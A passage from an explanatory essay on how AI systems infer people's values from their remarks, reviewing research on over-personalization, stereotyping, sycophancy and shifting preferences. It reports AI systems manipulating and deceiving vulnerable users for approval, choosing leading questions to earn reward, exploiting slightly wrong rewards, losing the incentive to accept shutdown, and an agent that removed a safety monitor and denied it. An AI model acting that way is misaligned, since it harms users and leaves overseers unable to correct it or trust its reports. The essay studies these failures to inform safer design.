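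The paper's own method, C3PO, uses GPT-4 to write practice requests. Some fall within the scope of the feedback, and others only look as if they do. If the feedback is to answer Python coding questions with code alone, "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" mentions Python but should get an ordinary answer. Training changes the model's answers to requests within the scope and preserves its original answers to those that only look in scope and to unrelated requests. The results were 0.56 and 0.15, a much better trade-off than with reasoning alone.

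Larger models have the same problem. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by giving them the stored preferences of ten imaginary users and having the models write formal messages, for example to a tax official or a bank. Some preferences, such as bold formatting, suited the message, and others, such as a humorous tone, didn't. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" The table shows how often four of the models applied each kind of preference.

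| Model | Suitable preferences | Unsuitable preferences | Unsuitable ones, when told to be selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

The instruction to be selective is worth including, since it reduced the use of suitable preferences by less than four points. Every model could recall all the preferences when asked, so memory was not the problem. Turning on step-by-step reasoning made two model families apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable. The researchers had removed cases on which people might disagree, so everyday requests are probably harder.

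Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, examined where this goes wrong. On the same benchmark, Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to say whether each one applied. When it had to write the message, a judge scored its messages 9.44 out of 10 for how strongly they reflected those preferences. The researchers then asked models for the verdicts and the message together. In most cases the verdicts got worse, and the models mostly followed their wrong verdicts when writing the message.

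They measured each verdict with a score:

s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)

A score above 0 means that the model will apply the preference. Telling the model in the prompt that it would have to write a reply raised the scores, even before it wrote any of it. Suppose a model gives a preference a 20% chance of applying, which is a score of about −1.4. If the prospect of writing a reply adds 2, the score becomes +0.6, or 65%, and the model puts the joke in the tax letter. The models could still tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones about as well as before, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score removed much of the problem. A designer could also collect the verdicts in a separate step and delete the rejected preferences before the model starts writing.

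The easiest sign to spot is personalization in an answer that needed none. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes a user who asks whether DHL delivers to homes in Hoi An and gets an answer shaped by their known preference for convenience over price. In another example, from *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a user who had mentioned losing sleep over a new baby asks what a balance sheet shows. Part of the cause may arise before the model answers, since *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieve stored facts about the user even when they are irrelevant to the question.

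A model can also infer too little. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on preferences they could work out from a user's other preferences. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may well want natural cleaning products. Models did worse on these implied preferences than on ones the simulated users had expressed. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences improved the scores, so the models were partly failing to use what they could infer.

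The owner is more likely to correct the robot when it infers too narrow a ban than when it infers too broad a one. If the robot infers that only the kitchen is off limits when the study is too, it will enter the study and the owner will complain. If it wrongly infers that every room is off limits, it will stay in the hall, where nobody has any reason to comment. It therefore won't get the remarks that would correct this error unless it occasionally asks whether the ban still applies.

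### Filling gaps with what is typical

Ten remarks leave most of a person's tastes unmentioned, and a language model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people in general. This often works, as it did in the CLIPR tests for models that had no information about the user. But a high score from such guesses hides the cases where the person isn't typical, and the guesses may rest on stereotypes.

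Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations between scripted users and three small open models. Each user introduced themselves, sometimes stating their age, gender, race or social class, then asked for six pieces of advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to detect which group the model was placing the user in.

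The probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations on stereotypically Asian topics, such as miso soup, and in 7.4% of those on neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Stating one's identity helped, but Llama's probe still gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time when users stated their gender and then brought up topics stereotypical of another.

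Asking the model what it assumes about a person is a poor check for stereotyping. When users asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A better check is to change one irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, and see whether the inferred values change.

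Neplenbroek and colleagues could correct the error only when the user had stated an identity, by adjusting the model's internal activity towards that identity. When the user had stated none, they adjusted it towards "no information", and the answers often mentioned the stereotyped group even more. The study shows that the models assume an identity, but it didn't measure inferred values, so it doesn't show how far the assumption would distort a conclusion about, say, how much the person values privacy.

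Such an assumption does less harm when the system states it. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* uses the term "epistemic overreach" for building a reply around an assumed preference without stating the assumption.

Further remarks can correct a wrong starting assumption about a person's preference if they bear on that preference. Suppose the model begins 90% sure that the person has the typical preference, but they actually have a different one, and each remark favours the real preference by 3 to 1. Four remarks raise the model's probability for the real preference from 10% to 90%. But the model keeps its wrong assumption if no remark bears on the preference, or if the stereotype also affects how it reads each remark.

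### Words taken at face value

People say "it's fine" to be polite, "never come in here again" when they are angry, and "not now" without explaining what was wrong. A small calculation shows that systematic politeness harms the inference more than random noise does.

Suppose an owner minds the vacuuming during phone calls. Owners either complain or say "it's fine". Those who mind complain 40% of the time, and those who don't mind complain 10% of the time. One system uses these true rates. The other overestimates how candid owners are and assumes that those who mind complain 80% of the time. Both start with a 50% probability that the owner minds, and both receive four complaints in every ten remarks, the typical rate for an owner who minds.

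| Remarks heard | Belief that the owner minds, allowing for politeness | Belief that the owner minds, at face value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 33% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 20% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 3% |

The owner complains in four of every ten remarks. In the system that allows for politeness, every ten remarks multiply the odds that the owner minds by (0.6/0.9)⁶ × (0.4/0.1)⁴, or about 22. In the system that doesn't, they multiply the odds by (0.2/0.9)⁶ × (0.8/0.1)⁴, or about 0.49, so its estimate of the probability that the owner minds keeps falling despite the complaints. A misspecified human model causes the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning.

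The second system could detect its mistake by comparing its predictions with the person's actual remarks. It predicts complaints in either 80% or 10% of remarks, but the actual rate is 40%. Rising confidence alongside persistently poor predictions suggests that the system's assumptions about how the person talks are wrong.

Guo and colleagues measured a similar effect, but for indirectness rather than politeness, anger or bargaining. Their simulated users expressed the same preferences in four ways, from a direct statement to hints spread over several conversations. Scores fell as the wording became less direct, most clearly for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The other models rarely used the preferences in free-form answers at all, so the wording affected their scores less.

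It helps to make complaining easy, for example by asking "Shall I do this now or after your call?", so that a polite owner can choose without criticising anyone. If an angry owner says "never", the robot can comply at once but wait a day before making that a permanent rule. A system that has worked with an owner for a while can also estimate how often that owner complains about things they clearly dislike, instead of assuming a rate.

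### When the learner can change the answers

A question can influence the answer a person gives. Several participants in the Waterloo study said that the model's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. They may have been thinking it through, or the model may have led them, and it is hard to tell which from the transcript.

The problem is worse when the system gains from a particular answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The mother would recommend banking and the father medicine. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so a future banker can expect 10 and a future doctor 1. A child who wants the most reward will ask the mother, and will learn nothing because the child already knows her answer.

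The kitchen robot can be in the same position. Suppose it can earn 10 if the owner doesn't mind it charging in the kitchen, but only 1 if the owner does mind and it has to use the weak hallway socket. Half of all owners mind. A neutral question gets honest answers, and a leading one gets "I suppose not" from 90% of owners whatever they think. If the robot treats the answer as settling the matter, it expects

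- from the neutral question: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5
- from the leading question: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1

Training the robot to maximise its score will therefore favour the leading question, even if nobody programs it to deceive. The robot's wording affects the answer, and the answer determines what the robot gets credit for.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a test for this. Whatever the system does, its average belief after the evidence should equal its belief before. The neutral question passes because the robot starts at 50% and ends up believing "doesn't mind" for half of all owners. The leading question fails because it raises the average to 90%.

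But passing the test isn't enough, as a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues shows. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the rewarded one, so the average doesn't change, but the agent gains because losing on purpose is easy. They therefore want learning to be "uninfluenceable", meaning that the reward depends only on facts the agent can discover but not alter.

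A Bayesian system can discount answers to leading questions if it has an accurate model of how its own wording affects people. Suppose a robot's model predicts that 90% of owners will answer "I suppose not" whether or not they mind. The answer then carries no information, so the robot's belief stays at 50% and it gains nothing by asking the leading question. A system that turns each remark directly into a label or a rule has no such model.

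The objection also assumes that the person's values stay fixed while the system learns about them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. Showing them to him scores −100 before he believes them and +100 afterwards. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that counts Bob's reaction at each moment gets −100 + 9 × 100 = +800 from ten rounds of conspiracy theories, so it would convert him, and he would sincerely approve by the end.

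In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Average satisfaction would hardly reveal such a problem, and a random check of 50 users would include no vulnerable ones 36% of the time. Because the users were simulated, the study shows what this kind of training rewards, but not how often real people would be manipulated or deceived.

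Two warning signs are that approval rises while the things people said beforehand they wanted don't happen, and that people's answers depend on how the system words the question. Designers can record people's views before the system starts talking to them, fix the wording of important questions in advance, and avoid rewarding the part of the system that picks the questions when the answers are convenient. These steps don't settle which preferences should count when a person's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding this, and each one either encouraged unwanted influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable action.

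### Agreeing with the person it has inferred

A system can also distort its own evidence by using what it has already inferred about a person. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from each of 38 students, about 90 questions per person. They had a language model condense each history into a profile of the user. Then they asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from online posts whose readers had judged the writer to be at fault.

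With no information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave answers that suggested no fault 30% of the time. Adding a user profile was associated with a rise in that rate of 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but with no significant change for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which may account for some of the effect. Some models also became more agreeable after long machine-written conversations with no details about the user, by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout.

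Students rated how well each political explanation matched their own views. Giving the model the conversation history made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the model had inferred the student's politics correctly.

This matters for learning values because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. If the system infers that someone holds a view, writes an answer that agrees with it, and counts their approval as further evidence, it will grow more confident without learning anything new. Jain and colleagues didn't test whether the students' opinions changed. A sensible precaution is to collect evidence about a person's values from answers written without the profile.

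Stored beliefs can also affect factual answers. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked factual questions after conversations in which the user had mentioned a related belief or preference. A user's fondness for a city, for example, is not evidence that it is the capital. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of the questions correctly without the conversation and 62% with it.

### Old conclusions about a person who has changed

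Suppose the robot has heard fifty remarks that favour oat milk, each by odds of 2 to 1, and its owner then comes to prefer cow's milk. If the robot's model assumes that tastes never change, the owner will have to make fifty equally strong remarks in favour of cow's milk to bring the odds back to even. The mistake therefore lasts longer if the robot has served its owner for longer.

Giving older remarks less weight fixes this. If each new remark reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, the fifty old remarks count for about as much as ten new ones, and seven remarks in favour of cow's milk outweigh them. But the robot also forgets lasting preferences that the owner seldom mentions, such as a nut allergy, so choosing a different rate for each kind of preference makes more sense.

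A language model can understand from a single remark, such as "I've gone back to cow's milk", that a person's preference has changed, and still follow the older statement. Xiang and colleagues tested this with conversations in which the user changes or reverses a preference. With one memory system, Qwen3-8B had both the old and the new preference in its context 99% of the time, but answered correctly in only 24% of those cases. With another memory system, it answered correctly 53% of the time when its context included only the new preference and 26% when it included both.

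The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, given the whole conversation, was right 78% of the time and followed the outdated preference 16% of the time. When a popular memory system extracted the facts first, the figures were 57% and 41%. Condensing a conversation can evidently lose which statement came later, so a system needs to date stored preferences and mark any that the person withdraws. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) also tests whether a system stops using preferences that the user has explicitly asked it to remove.

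Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy across all the tasks by 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory system. A general warning to use memory with care helped when memory conflicted with facts, but it reduced accuracy by 13 to 21 points when the model should have used the preference.

A run of corrections after a long quiet period is a natural sign that someone has changed. But a system can also infer a change that hasn't happened. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* counts this as another form of overreach. Even a real change doesn't always cancel what the person said earlier. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. A system that understands both requests still has to decide which one to act on.

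### Which errors more responses correct

More remarks help when they would be different if the conclusion were wrong, and when the system interprets that difference correctly. In the politeness calculation the system misinterprets the difference, while in the kitchen fan example every remark is about the same combination, so the remarks would be the same even if the conclusion were wrong.

| Error | Effect of more remarks of the same kind | What helps instead |
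|---|---|---|
| Something the model can't see | Corrects occasional misreadings, entrenches a permanent blind spot | A fuller record |
| Wrong feature | No effect while the features change together | Changing one feature at a time |
| Reaches too far | Entrenches a ban, because the agent stays away | Occasionally asking about the edges |
| Not far enough | Corrects it, one complaint at a time | Asking for the reason |
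| Typical assumptions | Corrects them if the remarks touch on the subject | Asking about the gaps |
| Face value | Entrenches a consistent habit of speech, averages out random noise | Checking predicted against actual complaints |
| Influence on the answers | Entrenches it | Views recorded beforehand |
| A change in the person | Corrects it slowly, and more slowly the longer the history | Dates, and fading old evidence |

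Better models appear to make fewer of some of these errors. The large gap between Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash suggests that more capable models keep better track of changed preferences. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the agreement of GPT-5.1, the newest model, did not rise significantly with either the profile or the conversations, though one model is thin evidence for a trend. GPT-5 made more use of indirectly expressed preferences than the other models tested, though its scores fell as the hints became vaguer.

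Progress on scope is less clear. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, the models that applied suitable preferences most reliably also tended to apply unsuitable ones. More reasoning didn't help in those tests or in Jang and colleagues' experiments. A short instruction made a bigger difference for Gemini 3 Pro than switching to any other model in the comparison. Newer models may do better, since developers can train against this fault.

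Better interpretation of what a person says won't reveal a toy outside the camera's view, or distinguish the role of a fan from that of a kitchen when the two always appear together. A more capable model could at least notice that the evidence is insufficient and ask. The model's influence on people's answers may well get worse as it becomes more capable, because a model that predicts answers more accurately can also choose questions more effectively to get the answers it is rewarded for.

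## Testing the inferred values and deciding how far to act on them

A summary of someone's values can read well and still contain any of these errors. To check for them, a designer has to use the summary to make predictions that the person's own judgments could contradict.

### A test in five steps

Suppose the household robot's language model has inferred from sixty remarks that the owner wants the robot out of any room they are using because they dislike the camera. A designer could test this inference as follows.

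1. **Hold out judged cases.** The owner judges some extra cases that the language model never sees. Cases from the same evening should all go on the same side of the split, or the system can score well by repeating verdicts on near-copies.
2. **Predict them.** The system predicts each verdict and attaches a probability. Nobody edits the statement after this point.
3. **Compare with two cheap guesses.** The majority guess always gives the owner's most common verdict. The average-person guess comes from a language model that knows nothing about this owner.
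4. **Try a new kind of case.** If all the remarks were about charging, the designer can test on cleaning, or on a tablet with a camera.
5. **Try to break the statement.** The designer shows the owner the statement with cases where a rival explanation predicts the opposite verdict. For example, may the robot stay in the room with a cap over its lens? If the owner still objects, the camera isn't the whole reason.

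| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions on held-out cases | The statement fits familiar situations | Whether a cheap guess would do as well |
| Better than the majority guess | The system can tell good actions from bad ones | Whether it has learned anything about this owner |
| Better than the average-person guess | It has learned something individual | Whether that applies in new situations |
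| Good predictions on a new kind of case | The statement generalises that far | Other kinds of case, especially rare ones |
| The statement survives attempts to break it | The obvious rivals are wrong | Rivals nobody thought of |

Guessing what an average person would decide can be hard to beat. In the CLIPR tests, models with no information about the user correctly predicted 78.7% of the unfamiliar decisions, so a score of 80% there would show very little about whether the inferred values helped. It also helps to ask the owner to judge a few cases again a week later. If the owner gives the same verdict only 85% of the time, a system that scores 80% has little room to improve.

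### Why a person's approval is weak evidence

Asking the owner whether the summary is right is not a substitute for these tests. People agree out of politeness, and almost anyone would accept "You value your privacy, but also convenience." The owner may also have no settled preference to compare the summary with.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. They could then state a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of the cases where they had asked for an explanation. Someone who has never thought about necklines may well approve a summary that misstates which neckline they would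 prefer.

The researchers then built simulated shoppers with the same limitation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start. After five turns of conversation, the agent and shopper together found it only 27.6% of the time. Sometimes the right product was on the agent's list, but the shopper didn't yet know enough to pick it. In that situation, the shopper's approval of a recommendation is poor evidence that the agent understood them.

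A designer can test whether an owner's approval is good evidence by showing them a statement inferred from someone else's remarks alongside one inferred from their own. If the owner approves both, their approval is little evidence that their own statement is accurate. A rejection is more useful, especially one with a reason, such as "No, it's the noise."

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the system predicts 14 of 20 held-out cases correctly, which is 70%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 46% to 88%, so the result is compatible with anything from guessing to very good prediction. If always guessing the most common answer scores 60%, the system hasn't clearly beaten it, because a system with a true accuracy of 60% would get 14 or more right a quarter of the time.

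To have an 80% chance of telling a true accuracy of 70% from a fixed 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, a designer needs

n = ( (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.1 )² ≈ 181 cases

Comparing two systems on separate sets of cases requires about 360 cases per system. Establishing even HyperTrace's seven-point lead over a running summary this way would require several hundred judgments per method.

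Few owners will judge 181 cases, but they may only need to judge those where the statement and the majority guess make different predictions. When the predictions match, both are right or both are wrong, so the owner's verdict can't show which is more accurate. Suppose they differ on 15% of cases and the statement is right on five out of six of those, which gives it a ten-point lead overall. The designer can run both on about 115 cases and ask the owner to judge only the 17 or so where they differ, which gives a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference. To measure how accurate either one is overall, the designer still needs the owner's verdicts on some randomly chosen cases.

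### How well current models infer unstated preferences

*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates remembering from generalising. An agent has to fill in details that a request leaves out. For example, a user has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car, and now wants a flight. The agent should infer that the user prefers to save money, and so should choose economy class.

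The benchmark has 4,695 cases built on 459 user histories. In *recall* cases, the missing detail appears several times in the history. In *induction* cases it appears once, so the agent has to use other choices to decide whether it was a habit or an accident. In *transfer* cases it never appears, as with the flight class. The table gives average scores for five models on requests that contain no clues. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the agent omits details or fills in wrong ones.

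| What the agent used | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
| A-MEM, the best rival memory system | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
| PREFINE | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

In PREFINE, a language model writes a hypothesis about the user's preferences after each session. A verifier, also a language model, checks against the whole history whether the evidence supports the hypothesis, whether it is general enough, whether an agent could act on it, and whether it holds over time. If the hypothesis fails, the verifier explains why and the first model revises it, up to five times. CLIPR also tests new rules before accepting them, but it tests them on recent decisions.

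Most of the gain comes from checking the hypotheses. In a comparison averaged over three smaller models, unchecked hypotheses scored 21.5 on requests with no clues, lower than the 29.7 scored using the full history. Checking them with a verifier raised the score to 57.9.

Here the agent learns from past conversations and tool calls, not from remarks about its actions. The researchers assembled many of the users from unrelated dialogues and made sure that the target preference appeared more often than competing ones in every history, so these users are more consistent than real people. A transfer score of 32.3 under these conditions is therefore a reason for caution about new kinds of cases, although GPT-5 scored higher with PREFINE, at 39.9.

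*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulated six months of conversation in which life events changed the user's preferences. For example, one user who liked Socratic discussion became a chief executive and began to want direct advice, but never said so. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right one of five replies 52.8% of the time. The test was unusually hard because it included only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history. But all 25 models chose the reply that fit the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies. For two of the newest models, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

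To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. After 17.5% of the planned events that took place, such as a new experience, at least two of six related preferences had changed by three or more points on a seven-point scale. A test that an agent passed may therefore be out of date three months later, and a life event is a good occasion to repeat the test.

Writing preferences down doesn't always help. On hard shopping cases in *APeB* (2026), three models given the raw history put the right product first 23% to 25% of the time. Replacing that history with written preferences raised two of the scores by one or two points and left GPT-5.2's almost unchanged. *ComPASS* (2026), which tests agents that offer social support, is closer to learning from responses because its history includes users' feedback. With that history, all the large models matched users'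 preferences better, but the general-purpose small models did worse.

### When to act and when to ask

A test score gives the designer some idea of how often the system is right. Whether the agent should act also depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the owner would approve, L the cost of a mistake and q the cost of interrupting the owner with a question. The agent should act without asking if

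(1 − p) × L < q, or p > 1 − q / L

Suppose the robot estimates an 84% chance that the owner won't mind it charging in the kitchen. The penalty is 10 for a mistake and 1 for asking a question. Acting has an expected penalty of 0.16 × 10 = 1.6, which is more than 1, so the robot should ask. If the estimate were 95%, the expected penalty would be 0.5, and the robot should go ahead.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Confidence needed if a question costs 1 |
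|---|---|---|
| Dim the hall light | 2 | 50% |
| Charge in the kitchen | 10 | 90% |
| Order food the shop won't take back | 100 | 99% |
| Delete old family photos | 100,000 | 99.999% |

The calculation assumes that the owner can answer. If they have never considered the matter, the robot may have to show them two options first. Some people also mind being asked more than others do. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated users with different preferences that they did not state outright, such as how often an agent should ask for confirmation. Language-model judges scored agents that adapted to these preferences 18.5% higher on matching them.

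For the photos, the calculation doesn't work because nobody can verify the confidence it requires. Even after twenty correct predictions out of twenty, the error rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a designer would need about 3,000 cases without a mistake, and for one in 100,000, about 300,000. Serious situations are also usually rare, so an ordinary sample of household cases may contain none.

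Any estimate of the harm from a grave mistake is also a guess, and the harm may fall on someone who never gave the robot feedback. If the action is irreversible, the owner can't undo it by giving more feedback. It therefore makes sense to require permission for irreversible actions, however confident the robot is, and to look for a reversible substitute, such as moving the photos to a folder instead of deleting them.

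### Optimising for a reward that is slightly wrong

An inferred reward that predicts most verdicts correctly can still be dangerous to maximise. An action can score highly because it is good or because the reward function overestimates it. The harder the agent searches for the highest score, the more likely it is to find an action whose score is too high.

Suppose the robot's reward is high when it charges in an empty kitchen. In one plan out of a thousand, the robot runs its fan until the owner leaves, then charges. The reward function gives this plan the top score, although the owner would value it at −10. Suppose also that the best ordinary plan is worth 1 to the owner if the robot considers ten plans and 2 if it considers a thousand.

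- With ten plans, the chance that the fan plan is among them is 1%, and the expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.9.
- With a thousand plans, the chance is 63%, and the expected value is 0.37 × 2 − 0.63 × 10 ≈ −5.6.

The reward function is the same in both cases, and a random test of 20 plans would almost certainly miss the error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model in place of people's true judgments and trained others to imitate it. When they optimised hard for an imitation's score, that score kept rising, but the score from the original model rose and then fell.

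The more recent PREFINE experiments give a weaker hint of the same problem. Allowing ten revisions instead of five lowered the score from 57.9 to 57.1 on requests with no clues, and from 66.5 to 63.7 on those with some clues. The drops are small and may have other causes, but they are consistent with some later revisions passing the verifier without fitting the user any better.

Simplified users can distort training too. Saracay and colleagues note that if simulated users can answer any question about their preferences, the best strategy is to ask them many questions at the start. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine in their tests. The distortion can be much worse. In experiments by Williams and Carroll, models trained on users' approval learned to manipulate vulnerable users.

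A designer can limit the damage by stopping the optimisation when the person's new verdicts stop improving, even if the inferred reward is still rising. The agent can also stay close to actions the person has already accepted, or avoid plans that score well under only one of several plausible hypotheses.

### Why uncertainty is a reason to accept correction

If the robot does start on a bad plan, its owner needs to be able to stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, argue that a robot that is unsure what its owner values has a reason to allow this. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the owner decide. If U is the action's value to the owner, and the owner stops the robot exactly when U is negative, then

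E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of letting the owner decide, and the right side is the better of acting and switching off.

Suppose the robot assigns a 90% chance to an action being worth +10 and a 10% chance to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. If the robot lets the owner decide, and the owner knows which case is true, the result is +10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, where the owner switches the robot off. That averages 9, so the off switch adds 2 to the expected value.

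The advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain, and it can also disappear if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, letting them decide is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8, and the robot does slightly better by ignoring them.

The main objection is that a robot can be certain about values it has inferred wrongly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that errors in how programmers set up the possible rewards can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. If a robot has taken its owner's polite remarks literally and is almost sure that the owner doesn't mind the vacuuming, it could assume that the owner pressed the off switch by accident. A stop command is most needed when the inference has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the inference. Carey recommends systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions,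 for example that one small, verified part of the program works.

### Learning moral judgments with fewer harmful trials

An off switch helps only if someone uses it in time, and an agent that learns by acting may do harm before anyone comments. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied how to reduce the number of harmful trials. In their example, a robot penalized for stealing candy should also avoid similar acts that people consider worse.

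How well this works depends on which acts the robot treats as similar. In a simplified case from the paper, with two rated actions, the predicted rating of a new action is

prediction = c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the known ratings of two actions, c is the new action's similarity to each of those actions, and d is their similarity to each other. Suppose stealing candy and stealing a pen were both rated −2, and d is 0.6. If the robot rates stealing a phone as 0.8 similar to both, it predicts 0.8 × (−4) / 1.6 = −2 and avoids it. If it rates the similarity as 0.1, it predicts −0.25 and may well try it.

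The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of morally significant actions, collected people's ratings of them from 0 to 100, and took similarity scores from a range of language models. In simulation, an agent learned from the ratings of 25 actions over 1,000 steps and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Agents whose similarity scores were closer to people's chose fewer actions rated below 50 while learning, and did better on the new actions. The researchers found similar results for ten kinds of judgment, including fairness and honesty. The exception was judgments of an action's difficulty, for which closer similarity scores gave no significant advantage on new actions.

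This is one of the few experiments in the area that concerns moral judgments, but the agent received numbers instead of remarks. For the ten kinds of judgment, each number was the average of 20 people's ratings, so the agent learned a shared standard rather than one person's values. The method reduces harmful trials but doesn't eliminate them, and even the better agents needed some feedback on bad actions. In a real household, it would make sense to let the agent propose an unfamiliar action and learn from the response before carrying it out.

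### Instructions and inferred values

A person's instructions can also conflict with their inferred values. The owner might tell the robot to charge in the kitchen tonight, even though all their earlier remarks suggest that they want it elsewhere. OpenAI addresses such conflicts in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the October 2026 version, OpenAI writes that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to the Spec, instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value.

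According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German technology site, OpenAI's Model Spec holds that a preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. The model shouldn't store a one-off request as a lasting preference. Under these rules, the robot would charge in the kitchen tonight and go back to the hallway tomorrow. The Spec's guidance on when to ask the user resembles the expected-cost rule. In one example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when the payee's bank details have changed.

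The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their regret as a decision they have made. A separate section requires models to support correction and shutdown, however uncertain they are about values. Mowshowitz welcomes that section but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in difficult cases.

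Another default concerns flattery. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask for an answer from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. This default would also make users' approval somewhat better evidence of what they value.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet these goals. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week earlier the company had reported an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. KIberblick suggests that users test a model by asking why it personalised an answer. But the models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested seldom disclosed the assumptions that shaped their stories, so it would be safer to remove the stored preferences, ask the same question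 again and compare the answers.
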